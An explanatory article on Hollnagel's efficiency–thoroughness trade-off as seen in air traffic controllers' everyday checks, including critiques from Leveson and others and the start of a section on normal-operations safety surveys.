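# The efficiency–thoroughness trade-off in air traffic controllers' everyday work

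## What air traffic controllers are expected to check

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, on the ground and in the air, mostly by giving pilots instructions over the radio. Much of their work is checking things, such as whether the pilot heard the right altitude or whether the runway is empty. Under time pressure, people do not make every such check in full. Erik Hollnagel, a researcher on industrial safety, coined the term efficiency–thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) for how people divide limited time and effort between carrying out an action and preparing or checking it. Air traffic control is a good place to study this trade-off because the authorities write down the required checks in detail and investigate at length when one fails.

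Several controllers handle each flight in turn. Tower controllers manage the runway and the airspace close to the airport. Radar controllers at an approach facility handle the climb, and controllers at an en-route centre handle the cruise. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, with one controller or a small team for each. Near the destination the order reverses. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs most of this system, and its controllers follow the agency's handbook, *Air Traffic Control* (2026), last amended in July 2026. Other countries' rules differ in detail but cover much the same checks.

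### Before take-off

Before a passenger jet leaves the gate, its crew needs a clearance, which is a controller's authorisation for an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, such as a route or a flight level. (A flight level is an altitude in hundreds of feet on a standard pressure setting, so flight level 210 is roughly 21,000 feet.) The controller speaks the clearance and the pilot repeats it, which is called the readback. The controller must then compare the readback with the original. The FAA's *Radio and Interphone Communications* tells controllers to "ensure that items read back are correct".

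A controller writing in AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* gives an example of a missed readback error. The controller clears an aircraft down to 4,000 feet, the pilot reads back 3,000, the controller misses the difference, and the aircraft descends into another one already at 3,000. Correcting the pilot would have taken one more transmission. A missed error may stay hidden until the screen shows the aircraft departing from its clearance, according to SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* (2024), an entry in the safety library of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

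Checking a readback adds almost no time, since the pilot speaks it anyway, but it takes attention. The controller has to listen closely to a sentence whose content they already know in order to catch the rare one that comes back different. The National Research Council's *Cognitive Task Analysis of Air Traffic Control* (1997) attributes missed readback errors to people's tendency to hear what they expect, which makes routine exchanges quick but errors easy to miss. The Council's *Workload and Vigilance* (1997) points out that a controller can easily speak to a pilot while scanning the radar, but not while listening to another controller. A controller can therefore easily miss a readback that arrives during a telephone call from the next sector.

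The controller also records the clearance on the flight strip, a paper or electronic record of one flight's plan and clearances. The strip has fields for details such as the aircraft's identity, type and airports, and controllers write clearances on paper strips by hand, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Progress Strips*. The FAA's *Flight Progress Strips* requires the controller to keep this record current. Under its rules, when an aircraft is leaving an altitude, the controller may not cross out the old figure until the pilot has reported leaving it or the radar readout shows that the aircraft has left. Until then, the aircraft may still be at that altitude, even if the controller has told it to leave.

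Marking the strip mainly helps controllers remember things they have to do several minutes later, such as checking that an aircraft has reached its new altitude. The National Research Council adds that people are less likely to forget a change they wrote themselves than one a computer entered for them. Marking takes a controller's hand and eyes off the traffic for a few seconds, and it is not clear that the benefit always justifies this. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) described an FAA study in which controllers who did not mark strips appeared to be better at anticipating future actions. The FAA lets managers of automated approach facilities do without strips if they have backup systems and documented local procedures.

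The tower controller has to make sure that nothing is on the runway or about to land on it. The controller looks out of the window and, at some airports, at a radar display of the airport surface. The FAA's *Explanation of Changes* (2019) extended the duty to verifying the position of people and equipment, and the FAA amendment of 2026 makes clear that controllers may use position reports from pilots and vehicle operators. A scan takes only moments, but people search a busy scene largely one item at a time, so each additional aircraft makes the search longer and an omission more likely. The result also goes out of date quickly, because an aircraft may be on the runway twenty seconds later, possibly on the same controller's instructions.

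### Radar, transponders and altitude

Once a jet is airborne, a radar controller has to work out which mark on the screen it is. One method accepted in the FAA's *Radar Identification* is to observe the jet within a mile of the runway end, after the tower has notified the controller of the departure.

The screen combines two kinds of radar. Primary radar sends out radio pulses and receives echoes from whatever they strike. The echoes give direction and distance but not identity, and ordinary civil primary radar does not measure altitude either. Secondary radar relies on the transponder, a device aboard the aircraft that replies to a radio signal from the ground. The reply contains a four-digit code, which the computer uses to match the aircraft to its flight plan, and, in Mode C, the altitude measured by the aircraft's own pressure instruments. Many aircraft now also use ADS-B, which broadcasts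 a position from satellite navigation without waiting for a signal from the ground.

The computer uses these data to draw the data block, the label beside the aircraft on the screen. The FAA requires the label to show at least the flight's identification and altitude. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, the label for a Delta Air Lines flight has "DAL310" on one line and its flight level, "210", on the next.

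If an aircraft's transponder stops replying, the controller loses its altitude readout but can still see its position where primary radar covers the area. The controller then has to take the altitude from the clearance, the last good readout or the pilot. The FAA's *Beacon/ADS-B Systems* says that a controller who notices the failure must tell the pilot and make sure the next controller knows. These steps depend on somebody noticing that the readout has disappeared, which is harder than noticing a flashing warning.

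Controllers also need to check a working altitude readout, since the instrument or its pressure setting may be wrong. The FAA counts a readout as valid if it differs by less than 300 feet from the altitude the pilot reports. A controller who cannot validate the readout must not use it to keep aircraft apart. When a pilot first calls a new sector, the controller must also ask the pilot to confirm the assigned altitude. This takes one short exchange and catches misunderstandings left over from the previous sector.

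The controller can skip the question when the pilot has already stated the altitude, when a valid readout shows the aircraft level at it, or when the controller is giving a climbing or descending aircraft a new altitude anyway. At an approach facility, the question is also unnecessary when the aircraft comes from a colleague in the same building. En-route centres that share the same computer system generally don't need to revalidate a readout after accepting an aircraft from one another. These exceptions sensibly save effort, and they make relying on somebody else's earlier check part of the official procedure.

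### Passing the flight on

The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* requires the transferring controller to complete the handoff before the aircraft crosses into the next sector. This controller must also resolve conflicts with other traffic before sending the pilot to the new frequency, and pass on any information missing from the data block and strip, such as an assigned heading or a departure from the cleared route. The receiving controller must check that the mark on the screen matches the aircraft being handed off and state any restrictions before accepting it. After that, the first controller may not change the aircraft's path or altitude without the second controller's spoken approval.

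Controllers coordinate so that no aircraft reaches the next controller unannounced, or under conditions that only one of them knows. With automation this may take a few keystrokes, but explaining anything unusual takes a telephone call, during which both controllers listen less well to their pilots.

A handover, which the FAA also calls position relief, is the transfer of a working position, with all its aircraft, from one controller to the next. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) describes it in four steps.

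1. The relieving controller reads the status displays, listens to the radio and matches the traffic to the flight records.
2. The controller on duty briefs the newcomer on the traffic, on which aircraft are in radio contact and on anything abnormal, and answers questions.
3. The relieving controller states that they have taken responsibility, and the other releases the position.
4. Both review the position, and the departing controller corrects omissions and stays to help if necessary.

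The outgoing and incoming controllers share equal responsibility for a complete briefing. The FAA says it formalizes the briefing because "pertinent information is often forgotten or incompletely covered", especially when people rely on memory. Since July 2026, controllers have had to keep the relief checklist on display throughout the briefing. One of the sample checklists in SKYbrary's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses* includes current conflicts and their planned solutions, which radar screens don't show.

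A handover occupies two controllers while traffic keeps moving, and the FAA warns both against rushing. SKYbrary's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* advises the incoming controller to accept responsibility only when completely satisfied, and cautions against cutting the procedure short when vigilance is low. Even a complete briefing passes on mistaken beliefs as efficiently as correct ones, and the incoming controller, who was not there when the mistake arose, has little reason to question it.

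### Arrival and visual separation

Near the destination, aircraft converge on a few runways and fly closer together. Controllers can then use visual separation, in which a controller who sees both aircraft, or a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft, keeps them apart by sight. The FAA's *Visual Separation* permits this below flight level 180 if another approved form of separation exists before and after.

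When a pilot is to maintain visual separation, the controller tells them the other aircraft's position, direction and type, and its intentions unless these are obvious. The pilot must report having it in sight. The controller then instructs the pilot to maintain visual separation, or approves it if the pilot has both reported the aircraft in sight and offered to stay clear of it. If the aircraft are on converging courses, the controller also informs the other aircraft, and if their radar marks seem likely to merge, the controller must tell the pilots. Under the FAA's manual for pilots, a pilot who accepts must keep the other aircraft constantly in view.

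The procedure saves the controller much of the work of maintaining radar distances and lets an airport handle more traffic, but it leaves the essential check to the pilot. The controller cannot tell from the words "traffic in sight" whether the pilot is looking at the right aircraft, particularly at night, when several sets of lights may lie in roughly the same direction. A fuller traffic description or a second question would reduce the doubt but take more radio time.

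The jet's last controller is again in a tower, scanning a runway and listening to a readback before the landing.

### The warnings behind the controller

Two automatic systems can help when these checks fail. One is conflict alert, which displays a warning when the computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. The warning makes it easier to notice a gradual convergence that could be overlooked among other traffic. It can also appear when aircraft are deliberately close together, for instance under visual separation, so the controller still has to judge whether to act. The FAA's *Safety Alert* requires controllers to warn an aircraft they know to be dangerously near another. It also tells them not to assume that the colleague responsible for that aircraft has seen the danger.

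The other system, the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS, usually TCAS II), is aboard the aircraft. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and works independently of the ground. *AIM Decoded*, Angle of Attack's guide to the FAA's manual for pilots, explains that the system issues traffic advisories and also resolution advisories, which call for a climb or descent. SKYbrary's *ACAS* describes it as a last-resort safety net, and a resolution advisory takes precedence over the controller's instruction. The system suppresses resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground.

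Some of these defences depend on the same equipment. Conflict alert needs altitude data, and collision avoidance needs working transponders on both aircraft, so one failed transponder can remove the altitude readout and both warnings.

### Procedures and practice

Everything described so far is work-as-imagined, the job as procedures describe it. Safety researchers distinguish it from work-as-done, the job as people perform it. The two can differ without controllers disobeying procedures. The National Research Council found that controllers use both formal procedures and informal strategies learned from experience and from watching others. The handbook also allows for this. Separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts come first, and the FAA's 2014 edition told controllers to use "good judgment" in ordering everything else.

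Controllers need judgment about what to check because they cannot pause the traffic. An aircraft at cruising speed covers seven or eight miles every minute while the controller thinks. One common way to estimate workload is to divide the total time that tasks require in an interval by the length of the interval. If ten aircraft each need one ten-second exchange every two minutes, talking alone fills 100 of the 120 seconds, or about 83 per cent. The controller can scan during some of that talk but cannot call another sector.

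Work by Sperandio from 1971, cited by the National Research Council, showed that controllers handled an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. They can also cope by dropping minor tasks, asking a colleague for help, or holding aircraft outside the sector, though holding aircraft delays flights.

Postponing a check is often harmless, but some checks are only possible at one moment. Once the pilot has finished the readback, the controller can check it only by asking for it again. Other checks can still be made later, but the controller has to remember them, and heavy workload makes people forget such intentions. As more aircraft call, nothing on the screen marks the missed check. Researchers have also recorded controllers' errors in light and moderate traffic, so quiet periods don't guarantee that nothing is missed.

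## Hollnagel's argument that shortcuts are normal and necessary

When traffic rises, controllers spend less time on each aircraft. Hollnagel argues that people in every kind of work similarly leave out part of the preparation or checking. Usually nothing bad happens, but now and then the omission contributes to an accident. A shortcut here means a rule of thumb used in place of a full check. The term is not a criticism, since Hollnagel thinks nobody could do the job without shortcuts.

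### How the idea developed

Hollnagel, then at Linköping University in Sweden, had named the principle by January 2006. That month, in *Failures and ETTO*, Vinson (2006) quoted a web page on which Hollnagel attributed both the efficiency of human work and its failures to people's ability to adapt. Hollnagel thought it unreasonable to expect people "to be thorough when with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient".

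Hollnagel's book *The ETTO Principle* (2009) applied the idea to organisations as well as individuals. He wrote that both face the trade-off "frequently – or always". Hollnagel (2013), in slides also titled *The ETTO Principle*, used radio calls near Frankfurt as an example from air traffic control. He later wrote about information overload for *Goal Conflicts and Trade-offs* (2019), an issue of EUROCONTROL's safety magazine *HindSight*.

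The sentence about hindsight reappears almost unchanged in the 2013 slides. By then Hollnagel had added a broader theory of safety, called Safety-II, and his critics have mostly attacked that theory.

### Why nobody can be fully efficient and fully thorough

Hollnagel divides an activity into thinking, which includes recognising the situation and choosing a plan, and doing, which is carrying out the plan. The two share a limited amount of time. Suppose a controller has 15 seconds before the next pilot calls and needs 5 to speak an instruction, leaving 10 for checking. If a full check of the surrounding traffic takes 20 seconds, the controller must either cut it short or keep the next pilot waiting.

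In *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, Hounsgaard (2018) defines thoroughness and efficiency more exactly. People are thorough if they act only when they are confident that the action will achieve its aim without unwanted effects. They are efficient if they use just enough time, money and effort to achieve the aim. An activity needs some of each. Controllers have to stop checking at some point to issue an instruction, but if they never checked, they would sooner or later issue a dangerous one.

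Hollnagel compares this trade-off to the situation of a wild bird, which has to lower its head to feed and raise it to look for predators. The bird needs to do both but can't do them at once. Similarly, a controller who studies one pair of aircraft for too long may neglect a third aircraft, while a controller in a hurry may overlook a condition that an instruction depends on.

AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of the book, quotes Hollnagel's simplest statement of the principle. When demands for productivity are high, people reduce thoroughness until they meet their productivity goals. When demands for safety are high, they reduce efficiency until they meet their safety goals.

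This leaves open what people do when demands for efficiency and thoroughness are both high, as they usually are at a busy airport. The European modernisation programme SESAR aimed to triple capacity, make air traffic management ten times safer, halve its costs and cut its environmental impact by 10 per cent. In *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023) asks whether anyone can meet all four targets at once. The principle gives no rule for predicting which goal people will sacrifice.

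People can ease the conflict by being thorough early. A controller who updates the flight strips in a quiet moment can work from them quickly in a busy one. EUROCONTROL's *Principle 7. Trade-offs* (2014) calls this a thoroughness–efficiency trade-off, or TETO.

Hollnagel then argues that success and failure are equivalent, in that both come from the same source. People adjust their work to the conditions, and because time and information are limited, their adjustments are only approximate. These are usually good enough, but sometimes they aren't, even though the person has done nothing unusual. In a 2019 interview with PSNet, a patient safety website, Hollnagel quoted his colleague David Woods, who called failures "the flip side of successes".

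One of Hollnagel's examples comes from a 1931 book on industrial accidents. A circular-saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He had always done it that way, about twenty times a day for three months, without being hurt. He did nothing different on the day of the accident, so an investigator who looked only for that day's mistake would learn little.

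But equivalence doesn't make the shortcut as safe as the full procedure. Pushing by hand put the operator's thumb near the blade every time, while using the stick would have kept it away. An investigator has to compare the two methods, as well as the good and bad days, to see this difference.

Hollnagel's main evidence that shortcuts are necessary is the work-to-rule, a mild form of strike in which staff slow work down by following every written procedure to the letter. According to Hollnagel (2014), this works because procedures are written for days when demand is predictable, resources are sufficient and colleagues behave as prescribed, and on an ordinary day some of these conditions are not met.

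EUROCONTROL applies the same reasoning to readbacks. A controller who didn't know what to expect in a readback would have to give it full attention, and couldn't watch the display or record flight data at the same time. These examples are good evidence that controllers need some shortcuts, but we can't tell from them which ones.

### The rules of thumb

Hollnagel phrases the shortcuts as things people might say to themselves or to each other. Hounsgaard lists 17 that are about work. The controllers' tasks beside them here are hypothetical examples.

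| Rule | How a controller might use it |
|---|---|
| "It looks fine" | Glances along the runway without searching each entrance |
| "It is not really important" | Leaves a small speed change off the flight strip |
| "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" | Half-listens to a readback from a crew who fly the route daily |
| "It is good enough for now" | Stops a climb at a safe level and leaves the conflict above it for later |
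| "It will be checked later by someone else" | Hands off an aircraft with a doubtful altitude readout, expecting the next sector to ask |
| "It has been checked earlier by someone else" | Trusts a readout because the previous sector used it |
| "Doing it this way is much quicker" | Drops words from a standard phrase |
| "There is no time (or resources) to do it now" | Puts off a telephone call to the next sector |
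| "We must not use too much of X" | Fits a departure into a tight gap to save runway time |
| "I cannot remember how to do it" | Handles a rare equipment failure without looking up the procedure |
| "We always do it in this way here" | Gives the short handover briefing customary in the unit |
| "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y" | Takes a radar mark in the expected place for the expected aircraft |
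| "It normally works" | Relies on an aircraft to climb as fast as its type usually does |
| "We must get this done" | Keeps up the landing rate although the gaps are getting small |
| "It must be ready in time" | Starts using a new sector layout on the planned date, with training unfinished |
| "If you don't say anything, I won't either" | Ignores a colleague's habit of skipping coordination calls, and skips some too |
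| "I am not an expert on this, so I will let you decide" | Accepts a more experienced colleague's view that two aircraft will miss each other |

In his 2013 slides, Hollnagel separates these work-related rules from individual habits of thinking. When people are unsure, they tend to choose the explanation that best resembles what they see (similarity matching) or the one that has most often been right (frequency gambling). They may also reject information that conflicts with their choice. A controller who hears the expected altitude in a wrong readback is probably thinking this way, and may not be aware of having skipped anything.

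Organisations take shortcuts too. They cut redundancy and seemingly unnecessary costs, and press staff to meet production targets. They may also ask staff to report only problems, which saves paperwork but leads managers to assume that all is well when they receive no reports. They may put staff in a double bind, for example by telling them that safety comes first while rewarding output. Hollnagel considers managers' trade-offs at least as important as those of front-line staff, because managers are far from the operation in place and time and often lack information about it.

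The Greek controller Stathis Malakis gives an example from a control tower in *Making Sense of Goal Conflicts and Tradeoffs in Air Traffic Management*. A security delay in the terminal makes a flight miss its departure slot. The new slot is an hour later, but the destination airport closes at night. Meanwhile, the airport operator has given the flight's parking stand to an arriving aircraft, which is waiting on the taxiway. The controllers are already working above capacity and may decide to cancel the restriction and let the flight leave early. They could manage each demand by itself, but they have to deal with all of them together.

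A trade-off can also help one controller but make work harder for another. Pilots like direct routes, and a controller who offers them looks skilful. But the aircraft gains nothing by arriving sooner if the destination has no free stands. The crew may also be too high and too fast, approaching a different runway from the one they prepared for.

Managers face similar choices over training. Training every controller for every sector takes longer but makes it easier to cover absences and large failures. Letting controllers specialise makes ordinary days run more smoothly but leaves fewer people able to step in. Malakis thinks organisations often leave controllers to make up for inadequate planning, time or resources, and that procedures and training rarely mention the trade-offs involved.

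### Responses to too much information

Hollnagel distinguishes information pull, such as a controller choosing when to look at a radar display, from information push, such as a call from a pilot. Push makes overload more likely because the information arrives whether or not the person is ready for it. He defines overload as a mismatch between the rate at which information arrives and a person's capacity to process it, so traffic that a controller could manage an hour earlier may overload them once they are tired.

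In his 2019 article, Hollnagel describes seven responses to overload, which he credits to J. G. Miller's *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology* (1960), a paper in a psychiatric journal. The responses range roughly from mild to drastic, and each has a likely equivalent in a controller's work.

- Reduced precision means looking at everything, but superficially. The controller scans every data block without working out how fast each pair of aircraft is converging.
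- Filtering means ignoring some categories of information. The controller might disregard aircraft far below the busy levels.
- Cutting categories means making coarser distinctions. Instead of ranking conflicts by urgency, the controller sorts aircraft into "problem" and "no problem".
- Queuing means putting information aside for later, as when a controller tells a pilot to stand by.
- Omission means dropping information for good, because there will be no time to come back to it.
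- Decentralisation means getting help from other people or from machines. A supervisor can open a second position and split the sector.
- Escape means leaving the situation, or denying that there is a problem. A controller can't safely walk away from traffic, so denial is the likelier form.

The list is more specific than the general principle because it distinguishes responses with different risks. Queuing a request for a smoother altitude leaves the pilot less comfortable, but a controller can't put off listening to a readback. Decentralisation is the only response on the list that adds capacity, but it takes effort to arrange. If a supervisor waits until the overload is obvious, the controller may be too busy to explain the traffic to a newcomer.

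Hollnagel also points out that these responses can leave people with too little information. A controller who has filtered out part of the traffic has to fill the gaps by extrapolating or by assuming that the situation is typical.

### Seconds saved at Frankfurt

The Frankfurt example shows why a controller might want to save a second or two. In standard phraseology, the controller tells an arriving Lufthansa flight, "DLH123, Langen Radar identified, cleared OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed approved". Langen Radar is the approach unit, and the OSMAX 25 transition is an arrival route. The full call takes about 4.7 seconds. Hollnagel contrasts it with a call that controllers use in practice, "Gude, DLH123, OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed", which takes about 3.0 seconds even with the local greeting "Gude".

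At peak times about 50 aircraft arrive each hour, and controllers make about 14 transmissions to each, or 700 in all. If every transmission were as long as one of these two calls, the totals would be:

- 700 × 4.7 seconds = 3,290 seconds, or about 55 minutes
- 700 × 3.0 seconds = 2,100 seconds, or 35 minutes

The shorter call would save almost 20 minutes of speech every hour. Hollnagel's own estimate is lower, at about 11 minutes if each transmission is one second shorter.

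Neither total includes the pilots' readbacks. If each readback took as long as the call, an hour's traffic would need about 110 minutes of radio time in the standard form and 70 in the short one, so the example can't describe a real hour on a single frequency. Aircraft may use several frequencies during an approach, and many transmissions, such as a new heading, are probably shorter than this clearance and have fewer words to cut. The totals illustrate how small savings add up, but they don't measure how much time Frankfurt's controllers save.

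The short call can also be misunderstood, because it leaves out "identified", "cleared" and "approved". A crew based in Germany can easily supply these words, but a crew new to Frankfurt may wonder whether "high speed" is a permission or an instruction. If they ask and the exchange takes ten seconds, it cancels the time saved on about six calls. If they guess wrongly instead, the consequences may be worse. Hollnagel gives no rate of misunderstandings to compare with the seconds saved, so his example explains why controllers shorten their calls but doesn't show that they are right to.

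### When two checkers rely on each other

Two of Hollnagel's rules are especially risky together. If one person thinks "it will be checked later by someone else" and the next thinks "it has been checked earlier by someone else", a second check may be less useful than it seems.

A hypothetical example shows how much protection is lost when two checkers rely on each other. Suppose a careful checker catches 90 per cent of errors. Two such checkers working independently would miss only 1 per cent (10 per cent of 10 per cent). If each trusts the other and skips half the checks at random, each catches 45 per cent of errors and misses 55 per cent. Together they miss about 30 per cent (0.55 × 0.55), three times as many as one checker who never skips.

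| Arrangement | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| One person checks everything | 10% |
| Two people both check everything | 1% |
| Two people each skip half at random | about 30% |
| Two people skip the same half | about 50% |
| Two people each check the half that the other skips | 10% |

With these numbers, the pair does better than one careful person as long as each skips fewer than about 24 per cent of the checks. Which checks they skip also matters. Two controllers who both relax when the traffic looks routine will tend to skip the same ones, which is close to the worst case. If they agree who will check what, they can do at least as well as one careful person with half the effort each.

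The pair would have trouble noticing the problem from experience, because their checking normally works, as the careful single checker's does. If one item in a hundred contains an error, the single checker passes 9,990 sound items for every 10,000, including corrected ones, while the pair who each skip half pass 9,970.

### How shortcuts combine

Hollnagel calls the more general form of this problem functional resonance. In physics, resonance occurs when small pushes at the right moments build up into a large swing. Similarly, ordinary variations in several tasks, each harmless by itself, can coincide and reinforce one another until the outcome is far from what anyone intended. In his Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts describe each task in a system, how it normally varies and which other tasks depend on it.

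Hounsgaard, who works on health care quality in Denmark, used the method to study how patients with suspected serious illness reach a specialist spine centre. To save time for other patients, a general practitioner read only the headings of CT scan results, expecting them to cover all important findings. But the hospital staff had agreed to put only the main finding in the headings, and left out incidental ones that might also need action. Doctors at the spine centre normally looked at the referral and the patient's age rather than the scan, partly because they had to assess every referral the day it came in. They also assumed the hospital and the general practitioner had checked the scan.

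Each group had a sensible reason for its habit, but an incidental finding could pass through all three without anyone acting on it. Checking each group against its own procedure might not reveal this, since the hospital staff were following theirs. Someone had to compare what one group left out with what the next group assumed.

The physical analogy adds less than the example. Physicists can calculate when resonance will occur, but functional resonance has no comparable equation. Ordinary probability is enough to explain simple cases, such as the two checkers.

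Hollnagel recommends insisting on thoroughness at critical transitions between parts of a system, rather than expecting everyone to be thorough, or efficient, all the time. In air traffic control, these transitions would be handoffs between sectors and handovers between controllers, where official procedures already require explicit checks.

### Whether the principle predicts anything

The principle is easy to fit to an accident afterwards. An investigator can say that a controller who skipped a check was too efficient, or that one who spent so long on a check that another aircraft went unnoticed was too thorough. Hollnagel's claim that a trade-off "is never wrong in itself" makes the problem worse, because it gives investigators no way to tell a reasonable shortcut from a reckless one.

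Testing the principle requires stating in advance what people will do. One prediction is that controllers check less as traffic rises, and more when managers credibly put safety first. Another is that they first drop the checks that rarely find anything or that a colleague is likely to repeat. The 1971 finding that controllers spent less time on each aircraft in heavier traffic supports the first prediction, but the finding was already known long before Hollnagel named the principle.

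Errors in light traffic are harder to explain by time pressure. Hollnagel can plausibly reply that people also save effort, and that they favor efficiency over thoroughness when they assume there is little risk. But if busy controllers skip checks to save time and idle ones skip them because they feel safe, the principle is little help in predicting when trouble will occur. Such predictions would require separate measurements of workload and perceived risk, taken before anyone knows the outcome.

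Reviewers and practitioners disagree about how useful Hollnagel's idea is. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009) called it "a great concept looking for a useful application", but suggested it might help people design new procedures. Hounsgaard reports that after six years of using the 17 rules, she finds them helpful for predicting how people's work will vary. She doesn't compare her predictions with those of an experienced analyst unfamiliar with the rules.

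Some failures don't look like trade-offs. For example, a controller might promise a pilot a higher altitude in five minutes and then forget, which is not a choice. If the controller had left the flight strip unmarked to save a few seconds, Hollnagel's idea would explain why nothing reminded them. But if they marked the strip, followed the procedure and still forgot, calling the lapse a trade-off doesn't explain it.

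A controller who mishears an expected readback doesn't decide to mishear it, but relying on expectation saves attention, and a person can adjust how much to rely on it. Hollnagel, in his simplest statement of the principle, says people "make a choice" between efficiency and thoroughness. That description fits a postponed telephone call better than it fits habits of perception. The principle is most useful where a person could have done the fuller check and had some reason, conscious or not, to skip it.

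### Safety-II and its critics

Hollnagel later developed the equivalence of success and failure into a general theory of safety. In what he calls Safety-I, safety means having as few adverse outcomes as possible, and people look for the causes of accidents to remove them. In Safety-II, safety means being able to succeed under varying conditions, and people study how work normally goes well. He argues that if one event in 10,000 goes wrong, investigators who study only that event ignore the 9,999 that go well. He also observes that people commonly blame humans for 80 to 90 per cent of failures but seldom ask how much humans contribute to the successes.

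Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has worked in safety engineering for forty years, rejects much of this. In *Safety III* (2020), she calls Safety-I a straw man. Hollnagel says accident analysts assume that designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson replies that she has never met an engineer who believed this and that engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns". She also complains that he gives almost no citations for the beliefs he attributes to engineers, and that after criticising existing methods for 200 pages he recommends keeping them alongside Safety-II.

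That last complaint contains part of its own answer, because if Hollnagel wants both approaches, he isn't asking anyone to stop investigating accidents. The disagreement is then about where to spend additional effort. Leveson still thinks the choice matters. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes resources from methods that work better. In her view, it concentrates on operators' behaviour, whereas resilience has to be built into the whole system.

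The blog post *safe by design* (2020), from Surfing Complexity, gives a sympathetic account of Leveson's position, which is that engineers should design controls that eliminate or reduce hazards, and that accidents are therefore failures of design. Supporters of resilience engineering, which includes Safety-II, put more weight on people's ability to handle what the designers didn't foresee. *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, from patientsikkerhed.dk, says that Leveson draws on models and methods from the Second World War, but their age is no argument against them. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, credits the systems approach with much of the fall in aviation accidents.

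Hollnagel writes that under Safety-I, safety competes with productivity. Leveson disputes this trade-off, arguing that preventing accidents usually makes an organisation more productive, and that operators can concentrate on efficiency when they don't have to worry about causing a disaster. Jean Pariès, a former French accident investigator, answers this kind of argument in EUROCONTROL's magazine. He accepts that clear roles, honesty and trust make organisations both safer and more productive, but he thinks the two goals still conflict somewhat, because people who work faster are generally more productive and less safe.

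Hollnagel and Leveson can both be right, because they are comparing different things. A better design can give controllers more safety and more capacity than they had before. An automatic altitude readout, for example, saves them from asking pilots many questions. But even with the new equipment, a controller has limited time for each aircraft. In his 2023 slides, Hollnagel explains why the pressure tends to return by citing the "law of stretched systems", which says that organisations use every improvement to raise the pace of work. Leveson's approach can reduce the need for shortcuts if managers keep some of the gain as spare capacity, but controllers will again be short of time if managers respond to a better display by adding traffic.

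Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, groups Safety-II with resilience engineering and related movements as the "New-View" and argues that their claims lack empirical support. This is a serious objection to the claim that adopting Safety-II will reduce accidents. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that people take shortcuts under pressure, because researchers can check that by watching them work.

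Hollnagel overstates his case when he argues that constraining people's variability to remove failures will also remove successful work. Some constraints mainly affect dangerous variations. For example, a push stick keeps a thumb away from a saw, and the only useful way of cutting a board that it prevents is a slightly faster one.

### From shortcut to standard practice

Hollnagel mostly explains why a shortcut makes sense on a particular day, while two older theories explain how shortcuts can spread and grow over the years. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), pictured work as moving within three boundaries, past which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and workers push it away from excessive effort, so both tend to push it towards the limit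 of safety. In a system with several layers of protection, people may not notice this movement, because losing one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a group comes to accept such a change. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke up in 1986 after a booster rocket seal failed. Engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and judged it acceptable each time, and each safe return made the next judgement easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Unlike Hollnagel's saw operator, who came to trust his own shortcut, Vaughan's engineers had reviewed the damage together and formally approved the flights.

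Patient Safety Solutions finds the same pattern in a case from Hollnagel's book. A company flew sightseers in a vintage aircraft with inaccurate fuel gauges. Instead of repairing them, the crew dipped the tanks before flying, and this became the normal procedure. The main tanks usually held most of the fuel, but one day they held only the reserve, which was mentioned without emphasis in the briefing. The pilot asked whether someone had dipped the main tanks, not how much fuel was in them, and the technician truthfully said yes. The engines stopped soon after takeoff, and the crew made a successful emergency landing.

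Experience is a poor guide to whether such a habit is safe. The saw operator had pushed more than 1,500 boards by hand without injury. If the true risk had been one injury in 500 boards, he would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of pushing 1,500 without injury.

Controllers have even less evidence for judging whether a shortcut is safe, because the acceptable risk is so much smaller. Hollnagel cites a European safety limit of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours, or about one per 65 million. A controller who watched ten aircraft at a time for 1,000 hours a year would see 300,000 flight hours in a thirty-year career. Even if a shortcut raised the risk to a hundred times the limit, that controller would more likely than not retire without an accident.

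People therefore need another way to notice that margins have shrunk. Alex Bristol, head of the Swiss air navigation company skyguide, describes one case in EUROCONTROL's magazine. When he joined the company, he came to believe that it had reduced safety margins at Zurich Airport too far over the years by giving too much priority to noise restrictions. The operation was still tolerably safe, and no single decision had made it less so. The company persuaded its airport partners to accept some loss of capacity and to allow calibration flights at night again. Bristol thinks newcomers are well placed to question such a situation because people who have worked in it for years find the drift hard to see.

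## What observers saw on ordinary shifts

Several air traffic organisations have placed trained observers behind controllers on uneventful shifts to catch this kind of drift before it leads to an incident. The observers' records are the best available evidence of how often controllers leave something out and what usually happens when they do.

### How the survey works

The main method for observing ordinary shifts is the Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS), modelled on a survey of airline pilots. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, developed it with the University of Texas and several national air traffic organisations. EUROCONTROL/FAA's *Ensuring Safe Performance in ATC Operations* (2011) describes the procedure. An observer, usually a controller, sits close to a volunteer, takes brief notes, and writes a full narrative after the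 session. The observer does not record the volunteer's name. The volunteer can stop the session at any time and have the notes destroyed.

The observer then codes three kinds of event. A threat is a complication from outside, such as a pilot who doesn't answer a call or a colleague's mistake. An error is something the controller does, or fails to do, that departs from what the controller or the organisation intended or expected. An undesired state is a traffic situation with a reduced safety margin.

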